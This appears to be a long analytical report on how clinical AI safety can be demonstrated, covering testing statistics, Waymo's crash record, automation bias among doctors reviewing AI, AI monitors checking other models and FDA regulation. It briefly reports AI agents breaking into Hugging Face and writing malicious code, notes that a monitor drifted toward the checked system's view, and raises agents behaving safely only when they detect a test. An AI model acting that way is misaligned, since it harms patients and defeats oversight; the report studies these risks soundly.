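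Lorenzo Strigini has since conceded that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong. But in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, he defends doing the calculation anyway (Strigini, 2025). The calculation assumes the best possible conditions, so a company whose evidence falls short even under those conditions is claiming too much.

### The limits of testing

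Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini asked how anyone could show that software meets this requirement. They found that an observer who starts with no relevant beliefs and watches a program run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will run for the same period again. She would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before giving even odds that it will run for another billion.

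Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in a different way. They calculated that if a system had a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing a single copy until it first failed would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate reliability this high.

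Clinical AI doesn't have to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini themselves gave robotic surgery as a case where humans fail often enough that a moderately dependable machine would reduce the risk. People can measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 by counting harms. But by their formula, even after 30,000 renewals without serious harm, there is an even chance of at least one in the next 30,000 and a 77% chance of at least one in the next 100,000. One serious harm in 100,000 renewals could be a very good record, but a company should still expect it and decide beforehand how to respond.

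Butler and Finelli allow an exception that fits medicine better than aviation. If a system rarely receives inputs in real use but can process them quickly in a test, testers can run through a lifetime of use in a few weeks. A renewal program receives a request from each patient about once a month, but it could process 30,000 old requests in a day. Someone would still have to check whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli say often takes longer than running the program. For renewals, that would mean tracing what happened to the patients, and their old records would omit anything they were never asked about.

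Complex systems may still be safe, but a short test adds little to the confidence people had before it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer can expect a million hours without failure after a thousand-hour test only if they more or less believed it beforehand. That belief has to come from other kinds of evidence, such as a simple design and limits enforced outside the model. A company would set out this evidence in a safety case.

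### Driverless cars

Driverless cars raised these questions earlier, and a decade of results now exists. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Showing that its rate was 20% lower, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for 100 cars driving day and night.

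In the mailing-list discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones called one of these figures, 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles, silly. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough before people use it in large numbers, which is a different problem from checking the record of cars already on the road. I think this distinction resolves most of the dispute, but the evidence that is easier to gather still arrives only after the public has taken the risk.

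Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since supplied a lot of such evidence. On 24 September 2026, it reported on more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. It claimed 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* gives the differences as 841 injury crashes and 55 serious ones. Together, these figures imply about 58 serious crashes for human drivers over the same distance and about 3 for Waymo, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

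Waymo's total is now almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure was for a fleet with no deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. According to Clubic, Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to report deaths separately.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside group funded by American car insurers, has checked part of Waymo's record. Its study, published in July, covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that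 the results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Driverless-car companies must report even trivial contacts, so to make the comparison fair, the IIHS had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. The researchers put the share at only 22% of the 736 crashes they reviewed. They could calculate a crash rate only because Waymo volunteers its mileage, which companies don't have to disclose. Waymo (2025) also offers files that list each crash with its federal report number, so anyone can check the company's count against the government's.

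Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with everything else on the road, including old cars, so part of its safety advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in the same article that a company's summary figures can work as publicity and make unusual cases seem less important. David Harkey, who heads the IIHS, thinks current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. These objections don't make it likely that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but they make the size of the advantage, and how far it would hold elsewhere, less certain.

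### What carries over to medicine

Waymo's safety record is persuasive because it includes a known number of miles, a human crash rate for the same places, and crash reports that outsiders can look up. A clinical AI company could publish the number of decisions its system made, how often similar patients come to harm under doctors' care, and a list of serious incidents with identifiers that a hospital or regulator could match to its own records. Waymo's record also suggests that a company whose system is much safer than humans can demonstrate this fairly soon.

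However, crashes are much easier to count than medical harm. A car can detect a collision, and people nearby usually notice it too. A patient whose kidneys fail four months after a prescription renewal may go to a hospital that has never heard of the software, and her doctors may blame her age. If the company learns of only one serious harm in ten, 30,000 cases without a report rule out only rates of serious harm above 1 in 1,000. Even on the road, a quarter of injuries go unreported, according to an estimate cited by Kalra and Paddock.

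Sick people also come to harm when every decision is correct. On the illustrative blood thinner from earlier, 300 patients in 10,000 have a serious bleed each year even if every prescription is right. A trial that only compared total bleeds would need about 46 million patients per group to detect one additional bleed per 10,000. Someone therefore has to review individual bleeds and judge whether a careful prescriber would have refused the renewal. That judgement can be wrong, and the company shouldn't be the one to make it.

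### Ways to need fewer cases

A narrow task helps because people can list most of the ways it goes wrong and test them one at a time. Suppose 1 renewal request in 100 is unsafe, and 1 in 20 of the unsafe requests that the software misses leads to serious harm. If the software misses no more than 2% of unsafe requests, serious harm will occur in at most 1 request in 100,000. By the rule of three, evaluators could support the 2% figure with 150 planted unsafe requests if the software caught them all. Supporting the same limit on serious harm with ordinary requests would take 300,000 of them, with no serious harm in any. The shortcut depends on the other two figures being right and on the planted requests resembling real ones, which is plausible for one drug but not for a general AI doctor.

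An AI can be allowed more mistakes when they can be reversed before they cause harm. If a blood test two weeks after each lisinopril renewal caught nine in ten dangerous renewals before they did damage, the software could make ten times as many dangerous errors without causing more harm. A company aiming at 1 serious harm in 10,000 would then need 3,000 renewals without a dangerous error, rather than 30,000 without a serious harm.

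The same blood test would give an early warning. High potassium is more common than the heart trouble it can cause, and differences in common events can be detected with smaller samples. If it were 100 times as common, telling 1 case in 100 from 2 in 100 would take about 2,300 patients per group, instead of the 235,000 needed for the heart trouble. Kalra and Paddock found a similar difference in driving, where showing a 20% improvement takes 65 million miles for reported crashes and 11 billion for deaths. A warning sign is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm, and Penda's two studies show that fewer errors don't always bring a measurable improvement in health.

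Staged exposure limits how many people get hurt while the evidence comes in, though it doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as they learn, and Waymo still starts driverless service in a new city with its own employees as passengers. A clinical company could start with 250 patients and double the total after each stage in which nobody was seriously harmed. After any such stage, the rule of three implies that the next should produce no more than about three serious harms, and seven doublings would take the total past 30,000 patients. If the company changed the model along the way, much of the count would start again, so a company in a hurry would have good reason not to update it.

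## Whether human review catches an AI system's mistakes

A company may need tens of thousands of cases to show that its AI system rarely causes serious harm. While the company collects those cases, most current arrangements rely on a doctor to catch the system's mistakes. How well this protects patients depends on how many mistakes the doctor catches and how early.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 prescribing decisions in a month and gets 20 of them wrong. A doctor who checks every decision beforehand and catches 60% of the errors stops 12 and lets 8 through. If she instead checks a random 10% at the end of the month, her sample will include 2 of the 20 errors on average, and she will catch about one. By then all 20 will have taken effect. She also has a 29% chance of finding no errors, which could easily lead the clinic to conclude that the system made none.

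Sampling is better at showing that the error rate has changed. If a bad update raised the number of errors from 20 to 100, the doctor would find about 6 in her sample instead of one, and she would have good reason to stop the system.

A reviewer can also introduce errors. If the doctor who checks everything wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct decisions, she adds about 10 errors to the 8 she missed. That leaves about 18 wrong decisions, only slightly fewer than the software made alone.

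### What a reviewer needs

To catch a mistake, reviewers need information that doesn't come from the software, time to use it, the skill to judge the case and the authority to reject what the software proposes. They also have to see errors often enough to keep looking for them. The usual forms of review meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Prior review of every decision | Retrospective review of every decision | Monthly 10% sample |
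|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | She can question the patient, but often sees only the software's notes | She can also see how the patient fared, if anyone has checked | Same, and she has time to look up the full record |
| Time | Short, because patients are waiting | More flexible, but just as many cases | Ample |
| Skill | May fade if she only approves | May fade if she only approves | May fade faster, because she sees fewer cases |
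| Authority to refuse | She can stop the order | She can only correct it | She can correct a few cases and ask for a suspension |
| Frequent errors | Few, if the software is good | Few, if the software is good | Very few |

Retrospective review can catch mistakes that advance approval misses, because the reviewer may have new information. If nobody has tested a patient's kidneys, a doctor approving a lisinopril renewal cannot know that they are failing. A doctor who reviews the renewal six weeks later might have a new blood test, but only if someone ordered one.

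Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when software rarely makes mistakes. If it makes one error in 1,000 decisions and a doctor checks 50 a day, she will meet an error about once every 20 working days. A clinic could plant known errors among the real cases and remove them before they reached a pharmacy. The doctor would then have more errors to find, and the clinic could measure what share she catches.

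### Doctors who received wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias suggest that 60% may be optimistic. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received advice without errors, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with the sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

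The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines two effects. Some doctors did worse because the errors misled them, which is automation bias, and others did worse because they didn't get the good advice that helped the other group.

An experiment with mammograms, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, separates the effects better. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. If doctors caught prescribing errors at the lower rates, about 16 of the 20 errors in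 the worked example would get past an inexperienced reviewer and 11 past a very experienced one.

Almost a third of those later suggestions were wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate. The radiologists therefore had more chances than most reviewers to learn that the system was unreliable. But they knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, and they might have been more careful in a clinic.

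Training seems to help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents in which those at the higher training level had less than a tenth of the odds of automation bias, though the sample was too small for that figure to be reliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when they find its output harder to check.

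Showing reviewers the reasons for an AI system's recommendation does not always help them catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the AI gave a wrong answer to a doctor who had been right alone, and in 17 of those the doctor abandoned the right answer. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI's wrong one, but in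 only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the cases with sources that seemed supportive may have been harder. Even so, a reviewer who sees only the evidence the software selected is poorly placed to find its mistakes.

### Doctor plus AI against AI alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors and found that using a language model helped them little. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

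Better design seems to have closed much of that gap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians the same kind of cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave its opinion second and 75% with no AI. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from clinicians using it in either order.

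When clinicians answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The clinicians also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them first, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A clinic that wants two independent opinions should therefore record both before the clinician or the AI sees the other's.

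In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 101 American generalists on cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the doctors' treatment plans, but the plans still scored lower than those of leading models alone. The doctors often left out the AI's good recommendations. If they had added everything it recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the AI's, so the doctors evidently knew things the AI had missed.

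More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI recommendations were omissions, such as failing to suggest a necessary test. Omissions are harder for human reviewers to catch, because a doctor can see a wrong drug in a list of proposed orders but has to think of a missing test herself.

These trials tested doctors who used AI to do their own work, whereas a reviewer has the narrower job of stopping bad decisions. The trials suggest limiting how freely a reviewer can replace an AI system's decisions with her own, but they don't show that having a reviewer makes a good system less safe. She might be allowed to refuse an order or refer the patient on her own authority, but need a second opinion to replace the AI's diagnosis.

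### Doctors who approved an AI's consultations

Google has tested a review arrangement of this kind with g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that questions patients but may not give them individual medical advice. After the conversation, it drafts a note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan. A doctor can edit both and must approve the message before the patient sees it, so this is prior review even if it happens hours after the consultation.

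In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had doctors review the work of g-AMIE, a diagnostic AI, in 60 scenarios with actors. The doctors accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in 4 scenarios and made it worse in 13. When the same doctors reviewed notes by less experienced primary care doctors, their edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of scenarios, so review seems to add less when the original work is better.

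Vedadi and colleagues give some reasons not to dismiss the reviewers, who consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented. Many of the reviewers' edits shortened its long notes, for instance by removing its reasons for a diagnosis, and the independent physicians may have wanted to keep that material. The reviewers also said the software gave them too little freedom to contact the patient, who would have been their best source of independent information.

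In an earlier study, review took about 60% as long as a full consultation by text. At that rate, a doctor could oversee about 1.7 times as many patients as she could see herself. A company that promises ten times as many would need its doctors to read much faster, or would have to let the software handle most cases without them.

### Whether reviewers keep their skills

Reviewers can only catch errors they can still recognise. A 2025 Polish study, which *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses, raised the worry that this ability fades with AI use. It involved 19 endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. Before their clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious areas, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors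 at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced endoscopists found such polyps more often while using AI (in 39.5% of colonoscopies, compared with 31.9%), but the gain did not clearly last.

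The Norwegian result for experienced endoscopists is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish figures amount to a fall of about 27%, which is outside that range, so the two studies seem to disagree, though they counted different things. The Norwegian trial was also small, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

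Neither study can show what happens to a doctor who has spent ten years approving an AI's decisions and making few of her own. An easy precaution would be to hide the AI's answer in a random share of cases until she has decided for herself. This would keep her in practice and show whether her judgement was slipping.

### The moral crumple zone

Some critics think the reviewer is there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

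Wu and colleagues point out that developers expect doctors to check and take responsibility for every output, although the models cannot reliably flag uncertain ones. In Google's arrangement, the reviewing doctor remains accountable for the final decision, even though doctors' edits rarely improved the diagnosis.

Other evidence shows that review can prevent harm. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, clinicians' checks cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This kind of review may work so well because a clinician who has just spoken to the patient knows what the note should say. Human review also stopped the Mythos 5 agent in the UK government's tests, when a volunteer refused its malicious code.

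Two papers also suggest that doctors don't simply copy what an AI gives them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots used few of the replies that AI had drafted for patients and edited nearly all of those they used. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers could not tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessments. Neither finding shows that the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

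Elish's criticism is therefore right about some reviewers and wrong about others, and a clinic can find out which kind it has by planting errors for them to catch. If they approve nearly all of the planted errors, they provide little protection. Whether they should be liable for the errors they miss is a separate legal question.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

Software can read every case without getting tired, so companies increasingly use one AI system to check another. Wu and colleagues tested several such arrangements with three leading models. Combinations of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, which suggests the companies' models make partly different mistakes. But some combinations gave no improvement, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

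AI checks can also direct a doctor's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average judgement of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the two cues separately.

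In the earlier example, the doctor checked 1,000 decisions, 20 of which were errors. If an AI monitor flagged 16 of the errors and, wrongly, 5% of the correct decisions, she would have 65 cases to review instead of 1,000, and about a quarter of them would contain an error. She would have far more time for each and little chance to become complacent. If she then caught 90% of the flagged errors, between 5 and 6 of the 20 would get through, compared with 8 when she checked everything herself.

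The weakness is that nobody would look at the 4 errors the monitor missed. If the doctor also read the other cases and her mistakes were unrelated to the monitor's, she would catch 60% of them. If she found the same cases hard, she might catch none. Models from different companies can also miss the same errors, since they learn from much of the same text.

A monitor's interpretation of events can also shift to match that of the system it is checking, as happened when investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts. And a doctor may be less careful once the monitor has approved the software's output. *From Prediction to Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on clinical agents, predicts that individually safe components can form an unsafe system when combined. A company should therefore test the software, monitor and doctor together, using planted errors that the monitor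 is known to miss.

### When prior review can end

Whether prior review makes patients safer can be written as a comparison. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions she wrongly changes. If one of the software's errors does harm L on average and one of hers does harm M, review reduces harm when

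ecL > (1 − e)fM

In the worked example, the reviewer prevents 12 errors and adds about 10. If the software improved until it made only 2 errors in 1,000 decisions, she would prevent about 1 and still add about 10. She would then do more harm than good if her errors were as serious as the software's. But if hers only delayed a refill by a day and the software's put people in hospital, a software error might do 100 times as much harm as one of hers, and her review would still prevent about 12 times as much harm as it caused.

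Ending prior review would therefore reduce safety where the software's mistakes do serious harm before anyone can correct them and the reviewer catches a fair share of those mistakes. Renewing a prescription for the blood thinner apixaban is an example, if the reviewer has the patient's current laboratory results. The same applies when an AI agent makes a payment that the firm can't recover or alters a database that the firm can't restore. *From Prediction to Agency* argues that the accuracy of an agent's diagnoses isn't enough to show that its actions will be safe.

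Removing human review would probably not lower safety where a later check catches mistakes in time, as a blood test two weeks after a lisinopril renewal might. It would also make little difference where reviewers see only the software's notes and miss nearly all the errors planted to test them, though a clinic in that position should first try giving reviewers better information and more time. Where requiring a doctor's approval means that patients get no treatment at all, the harm of waiting is another reason not to require it.

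These conditions can change after prior review has ended. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending a system's actions when the conditions that support them no longer hold. For example, if the laboratory couldn't do the two-week blood tests for a month, the software would have to go back to waiting for a doctor's approval until the tests resumed.

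## Who checks the system before and after it is put to work

If a clinic's laboratory stops doing the blood tests that made a renewal program safe, somebody has to notice and put a doctor back in charge of each order. The company that sells the program may well notice first, but it would lose money by acting. It has a similar conflict of interest when it chooses which cases to test the program on and which results to publish.

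A developer's own evidence can still be good. The trial of the eye-screening system IDx-DR had preset targets and an independent referee, which left the company few ways to influence the result. Doctronic's 97% agreement rate is much weaker evidence because it came from the company's own doctors.

### Seven checks on one program

Suppose a US company wants to sell a program that renews lisinopril prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The company rents the language model inside the program from a larger firm. The table covers the program from the company's first claim to a suspension, assuming the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

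| Check | What happens | Does US device law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The company states what the program is for and which patients it suits | Yes |
| Independent test | Outside doctors write unsafe requests and mark the program's answers | No |
| Authorisation | The FDA reviews the company's evidence | Usually, for a device that could do this much harm |
| Local trial | A clinic tries the program on its own patients while doctors approve every order | No, though a state agreement like Utah's may |
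| Monitoring | The company and clinic track missed warnings and patients' blood tests | Partly, through general quality rules |
| Incident report | The company tells the FDA about a patient who died or came to serious harm | Yes |
| Suspension | The program stops renewing until someone finds the cause | Only if the FDA orders it, which it can do in serious cases |

Legal requirements are strongest for authorisation and injury reporting, but the checks most likely to show whether the program works in a particular clinic are largely voluntary. If the FDA doesn't regard the program as a device, federal device law requires none of the seven checks.

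### Which programs the FDA reviews

A company has some influence over whether the FDA reviews its product. The agency exempts decision-support software if a physician can check the basis for its advice. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that one new feature or marketing claim can change a product's legal status even if the technology stays the same. A program that lists a patient's potassium results and the relevant guideline might be exempt from review, but adding a button marked "renew" might end that exemption.

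Software that sends orders with no physician involved seems to fit that exception poorly. But the FDA has not yet explained which generative AI functions it would count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Sources disagree about how many generative AI devices the FDA has cleared. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, cites UpDoc's insulin program, which the agency cleared on 23 December 2025. The two may be using different definitions. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so its language model talks to the patient but does not choose the dose. The clearance is therefore a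 weak precedent for a program whose language model makes the clinical decision.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies electronic health record systems, used to require some openness about predictive tools in those systems, whether or not the FDA reviewed them. Developers of certified systems had to support "source attributes", which are facts about a tool such as how its makers trained and tested it, and to manage the tool's risks. On 28 October 2026 ONC published a rule that ends both requirements on 28 December, according to the National Law Review. Developers will also no longer have to submit plans for testing their products in real use.

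ONC relied on reports from developers that most clinicians did not engage with this information. This is plausible, because a busy doctor won't read a data sheet about an algorithm. But a hospital's purchasing committee or an outside researcher might read it once on behalf of hundreds of doctors. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, and a large hospital system probably will, but a small rural clinic has less bargaining power.

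ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate health committee, has drafted a bill called the PATIENT AI Act. It would specify which products the FDA oversees and which ONC oversees, with closer scrutiny for riskier ones. With ONC's disclosure duties gone, a product assigned to ONC could face very little checking unless the bill added new requirements.

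### An examination for software

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On its web page for the paper, the agency says that it is neither guidance nor a proposed policy, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Existing device law therefore still applies. Covington points out that formal policy could take years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance came well after its 2021 action plan.

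The paper would place each function on a grid according to how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting with no supervision, and how bad it would be to rely on a wrong answer. In FDA examples reported by Innolitics, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Telling a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high even though the software only gives information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rank.

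On Liu and Liu's autonomy scale, a chatbot that tells someone to stay home would rate A1 at most, because it only gives advice. The FDA's grid also accounts for the harm that could result if the person stays home. The agency is considering whether to rate advice to patients as riskier, because patients are less able to check it.

The FDA is considering an examination that would test a sample of a program's skills, reasoning that nobody tests a doctor on every case she might meet. The examination would draw from ten groups of skills, including recognising emergencies, staying within the program's permitted role, calculating doses and serving different groups of patients equally well. Examiners would penalise a program that sent everyone to hospital as well as one that sent too few people. They would test the finished product, with its instructions and limits in place, because the underlying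 model alone may behave differently.

A program that passed would then have to show that it works in realistic conditions. The FDA describes five ways of doing this, with increasing rigour and exposure of patients. For the lisinopril program, they might look like this:

- run it on last year's renewal requests
- run it on today's requests, but hide its answers from the people providing care
- have actors request renewals, some of whom conceal a new drug or a symptom
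- have doctors judge its answers to real requests
- follow real patients in a prospective study, perhaps with random assignment

The agency says not every device would need the last of these. Covington adds that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require, so the maker of an autonomous renewal program can't yet tell whether it would have to run a trial.

The standard of comparison is also undecided. According to Innolitics, the FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician in practice. The second is probably easier to meet, because a panel can correct mistakes that its members would make alone. Neither measures what would happen to a patient who has no clinician, the comparison supporters of "better than today" care about most.

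The proposed examination for agents would include tests of whether a program stays within its safety limits when planning, notices when one of its tools has failed, and stops for a person before doing anything irreversible. ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, has a programme to develop an FDA-authorised AI agent for heart care, which could become an early test of such standards. Evaluation awareness would be a problem here too, since an agent might stop for a person only when it recognised that it was being tested.

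### Who sets and marks the examination

A test can overstate a model's ability if the model has already seen the questions. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include published test questions and their answers. If a model can answer 80% of questions it hasn't seen, but 30% of a test's questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right, it will score 86% and pass a test whose pass mark is 85%. The FDA's list of problems with public tests includes this contamination, tests that have become too easy, and tests that don't represent real patients. A secret test avoids contamination at first, but every company whose model takes it learns something about it, so someone has to keep writing new questions.

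The FDA suggests that the people who mark the answers should be independent of both the device's maker and the model's supplier. The same would apply if another language model did the marking. Innolitics has long argued for using language models as markers because experts are expensive. It would have people mark perhaps 1,000 of 10,000 reports and use those marks to train a model to do the rest, with experts agreeing with the model more than 95% of the time.

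A fairly accurate model that marks an AI clinician's answers can still flag more safe answers than dangerous ones, because dangerous errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are dangerous and the model is wrong about 5% of both the safe and the dangerous ones. It would flag 95 dangerous answers and 495 safe ones, so a company that accepted its marks would put the rate of dangerous answers at 5.9% instead of 1%. But a doctor could read the 590 flagged answers much faster than all 10,000, so a model may be more useful for choosing what experts read than for replacing them.

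Independence also depends on who hires the tester. A testing firm that owns no shares in a company and has no part in its product may still want the company's business next year. If the firm fails many products, its clients can go elsewhere. Companies pay fees to the FDA too, but they owe the fee whatever the agency decides, and they can't take their application to a more lenient rival. A regulator could give private testers similar protection by assigning them to companies and paying them from a common fund.

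Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework for advanced AI, which Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) summarises, would subject agents in every field to outside audits. The proposal has no legal force. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met federal standards. They would publish plain-language accounts of serious risks, much as listed companies do for investors, and have to report incidents promptly, including any loss of control over an agent.

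Cantwell's model is the audit of a company's accounts, which is an imperfect model because companies normally choose and pay their auditors. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so an audit required only before release could have come too late. The duty to report incidents might have helped more, because OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

### Trade secrets

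The company that sells the lisinopril program can test the answers of the model it rents, but the supplier may not tell it which medical records the model was trained on or where it tends to fail. The FDA is considering a voluntary file in which a model's supplier would give the agency this information in confidence. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications. The file would not authorise the model for any use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

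This seems a sensible way to protect trade secrets without hiding them from the regulator. But the supplier of a general-purpose model earns most of its money elsewhere and has little reason to volunteer. The FDA acknowledges this when it asks what would make the file useful despite a "limited incentive to disclose". Device makers could refuse to rent models from suppliers that don't file, if enough of them wanted the same thing. A hospital still couldn't read the file, and with ONC's disclosure duties gone, it would depend more on what the FDA and the seller chose to tell it.

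### When the model changes

Authorisation is based on tests of a particular version. If the company tests the program in March and the supplier replaces its model in June, the clinic is then using software that nobody has tested for this purpose.

US law has a partial solution, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan together with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new application. For the lisinopril program, the plan might allow it to add new types of blood-test report as long as the program still catches 98% of planted unsafe requests. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized it to.

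The method works when the company controls the change and can describe it in advance. When a supplier replaces a language model, the company doesn't control the change, and it can't fully describe it in advance because the new model may differ in ways even the supplier hasn't noticed. The FDA has asked what should happen if a company cannot fully specify future changes during testing, according to Digital Health Insights.

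Innolitics advises companies to negotiate advance notice of any model change and "version pinning", in which the supplier keeps providing the tested version. Both are useful, but a supplier can still discontinue an old model, and then the company must switch to a new one or stop. The safest default is to return the program to prior review whenever the model changes, until it passes the original tests again. Cassidy's draft would let the FDA evaluate changes on a rolling basis, which could shorten that period.

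### How quickly monitoring finds a fault

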